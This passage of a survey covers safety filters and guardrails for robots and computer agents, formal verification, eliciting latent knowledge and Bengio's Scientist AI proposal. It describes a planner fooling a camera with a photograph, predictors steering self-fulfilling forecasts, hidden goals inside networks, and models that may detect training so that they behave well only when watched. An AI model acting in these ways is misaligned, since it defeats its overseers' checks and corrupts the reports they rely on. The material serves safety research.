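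In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed sequence, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. An alternative filter that estimated the probability of failure was hard to tune. Tightening its risk limit from 10% to 5% reduced failures only from 28% to 22% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

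Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. They trained a reliably bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those it lost only one. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

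The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the model had never learned how they move. They also note that a filter can prevent only outcomes its world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) has since used a filter of this type on a walking humanoid robot, running the computation on an external graphics processor.

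### When the world model is wrong

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a gap in the data can corrupt V. They trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a danger zone. For actions that would take the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving in as harmless.

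Their remedy treats ignorance as a kind of failure. An ensemble of networks predicts the next embedding, and u measures how much they disagree. The margin becomes

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. The margin is now negative if the state is a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. Reachability then makes the robot avoid not only unpredictable situations but also states from which it couldn't stay out of them.

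The table shows results from 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter in the third row also counted ordinary randomness as ignorance, so it often stopped the robot unnecessarily. Separating randomness from ignorance kept most of the safety benefit and let the robot finish its work. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had each collapsed a Jenga tower, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the old one.

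Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested such a filter on an error that all its networks shared. They put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter uses recent surprise, the gap between predicted and observed embeddings, to set a radius q. It then replaces V at the predicted embedding ẑ with the lowest V within that radius:

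V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

As long as predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car reached the slippery patch, the prediction errors grew, V̄ fell and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials in which a real arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best rival filter when the world model received delayed camera images.

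This method is useful against errors that build up, such as those caused by a floor that is more slippery than expected. But Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it is reactive, because surprise comes only after an action.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A filter could prevent every accident by blocking every action, so judging a filter requires its false-alarm rate as well as its accident rate. Engineers can limit missed hazards with *conformal calibration*. They take dangerous actions that were not used to develop the filter, score each one for danger, and set the threshold so that at most a chosen share, say 2%, score below it and pass. With 598 such actions, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score. A new dangerous action then has at most a 2% chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others.

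*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a filter with this guarantee can still have a serious blind spot. A planner pushed a ball through a small simulated maze containing a block, which was visible in the camera images but could be in a different place each time. The researchers built three filters and calibrated each to a miss rate of 2%.

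| What the filter uses | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's embedding | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| An embedding also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters meet the 2% target within sampling error, but the top one misses 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Its encoder had dropped the block from the embedding. The researchers tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The top filter classified both scenes the same way every time. The filter with a separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter,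 and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to about 7%.

This is good evidence for giving a filter its own encoder, although it comes from one small maze. It also shows why miss rates should be broken down by type of hazard. The calibration is also limited because its hazards came from random actions. A planner doesn't propose actions at random, and it may favour exactly those that the filter misjudges. Mootz and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

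### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

When a filter blocks an action, the robot has to do something else. One option is to ask the policy for more proposals and pick the safest. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested what this requires with robot policies that follow written instructions. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm pushed a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres or tilted a carried object too far.

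Bolla first used the simulator as a perfect world model. The filter simulated the action the policy proposed. If that action proved unsafe, the filter simulated 15 alternatives and two short retreat movements. On one set of household tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

Learned models did much worse at the same job. Bolla measured them by the chance that a model rates a dangerous case as riskier than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best learned critics scored 0.86 across all situations, but so did a critic that never saw the proposed action. When the critics had to compare 16 actions in the same situation, they scored only 0.55 to 0.56. They had learned that it is dangerous for a robot to be near a fragile object, but not which movement would knock the object over. Even the simulator lost 70% of its benefit on one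 benchmark when the positions it received were off by about 3 millimetres.

In 43% of cases where the policy proposed an unsafe action, none of the 64 alternatives was safe. Trying the two fallback retreat movements, without comparing any alternatives, gave nearly all the safety benefit of the full filter.

A learned filter can do better if its training data contain enough near misses. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements so that the gripper slipped or hit the table, then ran the altered versions and recorded what happened, which gave about 25,000 labelled examples. Before each movement, the robot's own video model predicts the result in two quick steps, and a small network scores the risk from that prediction. If the risk is too high, the arm backs away.

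In 400 simulated trials, the trained filter reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27% to 10.8%. Backing away at random also makes a robot safer, so Shan and colleagues tested random rejections at the same rate. In a smaller test, these reduced hazards only from 27.5% to 25%, compared with 10% for the trained filter. On a real arm, the filter reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 staged runs and raised three false alarms in 60 runs without an obstacle. The robot's success rate on ordinary tasks was 74% with the filter and 75.5% without it.

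Giving this filter the wrong proposed action reduced its accuracy by 37 percentage points, so its output depends on the action, unlike that of Bolla's critics. The training data probably explains the difference. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in Bolla's training set included both safe and unsafe options, while Shan and colleagues created such contrasts on purpose. But in simulated tasks that were new to the filter, hazards fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%. The method also doesn't compute whether backing away is safe, which would matter if someone had just reached behind the arm. And 60 runs are far too few to draw conclusions about rare harms.

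### Predicting what a computer agent's action will do

Agents that use websites and computers face the same problem, since they can't always undo a purchase or a deleted file. Their world model is usually a language model that describes what a click or command will do. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, which predicts the result of each candidate action before choosing one. Its purpose was to complete more tasks rather than to prevent harm. WebDreamer did better than agents that react directly to the page, and it was competitive with a search that tries actions and backtracks, while being four to five times more efficient. Real websites often don't allow that kind of backtracking.

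*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a safety check. A language model predicts an action's immediate effect and likely long-term consequences. SafePred compares both with a list of safety rules and sends a risky action back with an explanation. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a project changes the computer's main version of Python. The project then runs, but system services that depend on the old version break. A filter that judges only the current screen would allow the change. The paper reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, which consist largely of attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions.

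Later tests with hazards that depend on the state of the computer were less encouraging. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 harmless tasks on computers modified so that the obvious approach would do damage, although a safe one existed. Without a filter, the agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely. The best filter correctly classified 79.9% of individual actions in a separate set of examples, but it reduced unsafe completions only to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks.

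*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why such checks fall short. It tests agents with no predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with predictions that can block an action. The table shows safety and task-completion scores, in that order and each out of 100, for office-type computer tasks.

| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Can block |
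|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer here, but it required processing about six times as much text, and three of the four agents completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of confirmed safe successes from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM.

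The predictions often missed risks, especially those several actions away, which a predictive check is supposed to catch. Overall accuracy does not show these misses. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. A filter that allows everything is 98% accurate but misses all 20. A filter that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones is only about 95% accurate, even though it stops 18 harmful actions. It also blocks 49 harmless ones, so most of its alarms are false. If users respond by approving every blocked action, the filter no longer protects them.

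Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions on purpose, and some of the safety gains remained. Che and colleagues had found something similar when they rewarded agents for bad predictions. Being made to stop and reconsider may help an agent regardless of the warning's content. Conversely, agents still broke safety rules later in a task after receiving predictions that the researchers had verified in a sandbox. Researchers therefore need to compare a predictive filter with one that gives false predictions, as well as with no filter, before crediting its world model for the improvement.

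### Guaranteed Safe AI

All of these filters rely on tests of a limited number of cases. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving safety for every case the world model covers. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
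- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Suppose the specification for a tea robot is that it must never be moving when it touches someone. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot notices them at once and slows by 1 metre per second every second. If the robot is travelling at half a metre per second, it takes half a second to stop, during which it travels 0.125 metres and a person travels at most 1 metre. A controller that starts braking whenever someone is within 1.125 metres therefore meets the specification in this model, however people move and wherever the robot goes.

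The usual objection is that the proof applies only to the model, which may not match the room. A child running towards the robot at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot would have to start braking at 2.125 metres. The proof is valid, but its model leaves out running children. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that the hazards people most want to rule out involve biology, minds and societies, for which nobody has a model accurate enough to support a useful proof.

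Supporters have several replies, some of which Nora Ammann sets out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Every safety argument depends on assumptions, and in a proof they are at least written down, so experts can dispute them. The model can also use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If it assumes that people can move at up to 10 metres per second, no child can exceed that speed, but the robot has to brake whenever anyone is within 5.125 metres and may never deliver any tea. The system can also monitor its assumptions and switch to a fallback when one fails, although some failures leave no time for that.

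These replies work well for a robot or an electricity grid, where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and set limits with a wide safety margin. They are much weaker for an agent that writes software or talks to millions of people. AI systems can now write many formal proofs, which makes the verifier easier to build but doesn't make the model or the specification correct.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) offers a statistical safety guarantee for plans made with learned world models. It measures a model's errors on held-out data and uses them to compute a tube around the planned path that should contain the true embedding with a chosen probability. The planner must then keep the whole tube within the safety constraints. These constraints are learned classifiers, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the classifiers fail to detect.

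The largest public effort to build the full framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the actions of other AI systems in areas such as energy and healthcare. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a planned £18 million award for the programme's main machine-learning work because commercial models were improving quickly. It shifted its emphasis to mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. These tools could be widely useful, but their users would still have to determine whether the model matches the world, which is the hardest question.

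### Eliciting latent knowledge

A check can fail even when the world model predicts its sensor readings perfectly. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two simple examples. A camera doesn't show that a pan is too hot, so the model's embedding may not represent the danger even while it is happening. A camera does show a spill once it has happened, but the model can't predict the spill if the image doesn't show whether the bottle is full. A heat sensor would help with the first problem, and a scale would help with the second.

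Checking an action against its predicted outcome is harder if the action can change what the sensors report. Suppose a filter approves a plan when the predicted camera image shows a tidy room and an unhurt guest. A plan that puts a photograph of such a scene in front of the camera would pass, and the prediction would be correct because the camera would show that image. A planner that searches widely enough could find this plan without intending to deceive.

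Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and fools the camera with a photograph. They point out that a good predictor may well represent the truth internally. To predict how the camera's image will shift if someone bumps the photograph, for instance, the model has to keep track of the photograph, but it is difficult to get that information out of the model.

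The obvious method is to train another network, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the guest unhurt?" from the model's internal state, using correct answers that people supply for cases they can judge. But a reporter that translates what the model represents about the guest would fit those answers no better than one that predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe. The two agree in every training case where people judged correctly, but their answers differ when the camera image is misleading. More labels from people looking at the same images can't distinguish between them.

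Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the honest translator. Training could penalise complicated reporters, but translating an unfamiliar internal representation may be more complicated than imitating a person. Training could also penalise slow reporters or require answers to different questions to be consistent, but an imitator can be fast and consistent too. For each method, the researchers could construct a case in which it failed. In 2022 they held a contest and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, none of which solved the problem.

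Later experiments give more reason for hope about ordinary cases than about the worst case. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) searched a language model's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that many other signals have the same property, including what a character in the text believes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tested models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes trained on truthful cases still recovered most of the correct answers from the models' internal activity. But these models had learned to give wrong answers in a simple, artificial way, and the researchers could check the probes because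 they knew the correct answers.

Another proposal is to detect when a model makes a prediction for an unusual reason. Normally, the image shows an unhurt guest because an unhurt guest is there. If the model predicts the same image through a different internal process, a detector could raise an alarm without identifying what is wrong. The detector would also have to distinguish a photograph in front of the lens from a harmless change, such as a new lamp.

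A second camera and a temperature sensor would make the photograph trick fail for a tea robot. A more capable agent might be able to interfere with every sensor its overseers use. The overseers would then need a reporter they could trust when they can't check its answers, and no known training method guarantees one.

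## Whether a model trained only to predict can stay free of goals

An overseer could more easily trust a predictor's answers if the predictor had no goals that a false answer could serve. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal, wants to build such a predictor by training a model only to predict.

Supervised training adjusts a model to fit recorded outcomes. The model can't change those records, so training never rewards it for making an outcome, such as a spill, more or less likely. Reinforcement learning does reward a model for its effects on the world. Bengio claims that supervised training can therefore teach a model how the world works without giving it preferences about what happens. But the absence of a reward for steering the world doesn't by itself prove that the trained network won't steer it.

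A predictor without goals can still be part of an agent that pursues one, as in the planning systems described earlier, whose world models only predict. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They think a language model has no goals when it is just predicting human text. But developers can easily give it goals through reinforcement learning or through scaffolding, the code that prompts a model and acts on its outputs.

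### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose someone with a standard deck of cards asks a predictor whether the next card on the table will be a heart. If it answers "yes", they will pick out the queen of hearts and put it down. If it answers "no", they will draw a card at random, which has a 25% chance of being a heart.

A consequence-seeking predictor picks the answer most likely to turn out right. It answers "yes", which is certain to be right, rather than "no", which would be right only 75% of the time. A disinterested predictor, if allowed to, gives two forecasts, 100% if the answer is "yes" and 25% if it is "no". The higher chance of being right gives it no reason to favour "yes".

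If a disinterested predictor must answer in a single word, its answer depends on what it expects to answer. Let r be the probability it assigns to answering "yes". The chance of a heart is then r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.75r, which is above 50% when r is above one third. A predictor that expects to answer "no" will answer "no", but one that considers both answers equally likely puts the chance of a heart at 62.5% and answers "yes". A "yes" is therefore only weak evidence of consequence-seeking, while a "no" is evidence against it unless the model has recognised the test.

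Such forecasts can do damage when people act on them. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of collapse if a trusted forecaster publishes 10%, and a 99% chance if the forecaster publishes 99%, because customers then rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A predictor that chose its forecasts to minimise this loss would publish 99%, making the bank's collapse almost certain.

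*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes performative prediction as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment, and credits Juan Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept for predictive models. A published forecast q is consistent if

q = P(event | do(publish q))

The bank has two consistent forecasts, 10% and 99%. A forecast can also make the predicted event less likely. If people avoid a café they expect to be full, so that a forecast of q makes its chance of being full 0.8 − 0.6q, the only consistent forecast is 50%.

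One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each way people might respond. For example, a forecaster would give one probability that a bank will collapse if customers rush to withdraw their money and another if they don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if a forecast affects the outcome only through people's response, each conditional forecast has a single correct value. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly propose training a predictor only on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, but acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

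*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposes a test for self-fulfilling predictions. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the test but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments only when it is told they will follow its prediction, it may be steering them towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

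*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* describes another test, in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the system's reward now and raises it at the next step. A system that ignores the consequences of its choices should therefore never cooperate.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, with two main parts. The first is a world model that generates theories about what causes what and weights them by Bayes' rule. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

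The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions. Its answers should approximate the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. It can learn partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. They think the system needs real data mainly to find the rules, and that simulation can supply much of the rest.

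The system can also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by blocking any action whose predicted probability of harm is above a threshold. Suppose two theories about a corridor fit a tea robot's recordings equally well and have the same prior. One predicts a 0.1% chance of a scald and the other 20%. A model trained in the ordinary way could settle on the first theory and predict 0.1%. The Bayesian average is about 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the trip.

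### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Averaging can still hide a danger if most of the probability is on theories that don't predict it. Suppose the robot has three theories about a room:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of a scald |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will stay seated | 60% | 0.1% |
| Someone may stand up | 30% | 1% |
| A child is behind the sofa | 10% | 40% |

The average risk is 4.4%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the trip. If a child is behind the sofa, the true risk is nine times the average.

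Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already studied how to avoid this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If one theory in a set is correct, but we don't know which, the highest estimate of harm from any of them is at least as high as the correct one. To exclude far-fetched theories, the method ranks theories by probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 5%, the method keeps the child theory and the guardrail uses its estimate of 40%. Raising α to 20% excludes that theory, and the estimate falls to 1%.

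They proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory is never dropped, in which case the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate. This holds even if the agent's actions affect the data it collects. But the guarantee requires great caution. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024 and engineers want 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005, so a theory with a probability of 1 in 20,000 could be enough to block an action.

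Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible reward rules. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values of α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities failed often with a threshold of 10%, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

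The method also partly addresses the photograph trick. One theory might define harm as an injured guest, and another as a camera image of an injured guest. The two agree as long as the camera works, so the data don't favour either. A small enough α keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to cover the camera if the correct theory counts tampering as harm. But after a successful attempt, the recordings would favour the wrong theory.

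### The argument in three premises

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training targets the ideal Bayesian answer given a fixed dataset. The argument has three main premises.

**Training separates claims from facts.** Before training, a process called contextualisation marks measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and records other text as statements by a particular source. For example, "the tea is cool" becomes "the host said at noon that the tea was cool", which is true if the host said it, even if the tea was hot. The predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth could explain why someone made it. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, training on many web pages that call the Earth flat would then teach the predictor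 about the people who wrote them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

An overseer could then ask whether the tea is cool, instead of what a person would say about it. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will teach the model to treat the first question as being about the tea's actual temperature, because that one fact can explain many records, such as a thermometer reading, a host's warning and a guest's complaint. This is plausible for tea, but less so when everyone makes the same mistake and no instrument contradicts them, because the shared belief then explains the records just as well. The paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

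**Training ignores the consequences of predictions.** Developers may train the predictor to forecast what its answers would cause. But no part of training, including the choice of which version to keep, may depend on whether those effects are good or bad. The researchers call this *consequence invariance*. In its formal version, σ is a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The training loss J must be the same for a predictor Q and its relabelled version:

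J(Q) = J(σQ)

In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore rules out only preferences that break a symmetry. Real networks make asymmetric errors, so the researchers require the training process to be symmetric, not every predictor it produces.

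**Dangerous predictors are rare.** The system's guardrail compares the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. A predictor is dangerous if the system causes too much harm even with this guardrail.

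Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each through 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

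The researchers offer the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats errors as independent, and neural networks' errors are often related. The maze filter described earlier, for example, made many related mistakes because its encoder had dropped a single block. Similarly, a predictor that had never learned to recognise emotional dependence could approve all 10,000 turns because of that one gap.

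### What is proved and what is assumed

The main theorem can be written as

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The researchers group randomly initialised networks by their loss, before any training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result depends on how small C and R really are.

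| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal Bayesian answers are consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| R is tiny | Supported by an argument about high-dimensional spaces |
| C is small | Supported by the lack of any training signal towards danger |
| The predictor interprets factual questions as intended | Assumed |
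| A guardrail using the ideal answers would be safe enough | Assumed |

The last assumption matters because many individually acceptable releases can add up to a large risk, as in the gambling game. The ideal answers could also miss a hazard if the data contain too little about it.

Bengio and colleagues propose experiments but report none. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, though R could still be large if the search found none. Within a group, researchers could also test whether information available to the training process, such as gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, C may be large. To test the first premise, they could check whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X", and whether its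 answers stay consistent when they reword or translate the question. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

### Retraining on outcomes the predictor has shaped

One objection is that developers rarely train a model only once. Suppose a company runs two forecasters for a year, and one publishes a 10% chance of failure for fragile banks while the other publishes 99%. If the company keeps the forecaster with the lower loss, it keeps the second, whose forecasts ruin banks, although neither training run rewarded a forecaster for causing anything.

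Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers from choosing between versions of a model based on their accuracy after deployment. Developers may add new outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. This rule is demanding because accuracy in use is the obvious way to compare forecasters.

Retraining can also make predictions less accurate. Suppose a model warns that a corridor is dangerous, the robot slows down there, and no accidents follow. If the records omit the warning, the next model may learn that the corridor is safe at any speed. Retraining can instead raise a model's rate of false alarms. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that this happens when people rely too heavily on a model and it later trains on data it made predictions about.

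In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worse case, in which a model's predictions come true among the people in its data but fail in the wider population. The model then looks accurate when checked against its own data. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Such errors don't give a predictor goals, but they can make its guardrail miss dangers.

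### Predictors that imitate agents

Human text records people pursuing goals, sometimes by lying, so a language model that predicts such text well can also produce lies. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* argues that when scaffolding acts on a model's text, its outputs become actions in a control loop between the model and its environment. In that case, training the model only to predict doesn't prevent the whole system from acting like an agent.

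Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by returning the probability that a statement is true, instead of writing what a person might write next. It can then predict that a swindler will lie without lying itself. Its designers don't plan to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest letting public users ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. Otherwise a user could get dangerous instructions by asking what an expert chemist would do.

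A hidden goal could still develop inside the network, which might then answer honestly except when a false answer served that goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network may represent facts it can't express in words. But they argue that a network with a dangerous goal would either reveal it in the explanations it has to give or make coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. Their argument therefore depends on the third premise.

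Testing for hidden goals is also difficult if a model can tell when it is in training. In a study listed by LawZero, researchers altered the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence the researchers had targeted, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which developers have used in training to switch off parts of a network. The researchers discuss whether such signals could let a model recognise training. If so, good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

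### The cost of Bayesian inference

The gambling game had only 1,024 theories, so a computer could check every one. A room described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, which is far too many to check. Scientist AI would therefore use neural networks to approximate the Bayesian answer. According to the 2025 proposal, such methods had worked only for short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

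Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computation should bring the network closer to it. Until then, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding an answer when the network is uncertain. But engineers can't easily choose a margin without knowing how far the network's answer is from the ideal one, which takes too much computation to find. The 2024 paper lists a related open problem: an agent proposing actions might learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

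### The pressure to build agents

A developer could turn a good predictor into an agent with a few lines of code. The program would list 1,000 possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The goal would be in the program, and the predictor would work as before. Competition encourages developers to do this, because an assistant that books a flight is more useful to most customers than one that estimates the chance of a delay.

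Scientist AI's designers accept that people will want agents. They propose putting all goals and choices in code that people can read, and letting the predictor block risky actions. This improves on goals hidden in a network's parameters. But a program that compares 1,000 actions will tend to find those whose harm the predictor underestimates, as in the optimiser's curse described earlier. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse of the predictor or agents built from it.

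LawZero said in July 2026 that its current research included agentic extensions of Scientist AI. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, and the money should allow it to test its ideas on larger systems. None of the papers it listed in November 2026 included a test of a complete Scientist AI predictor.
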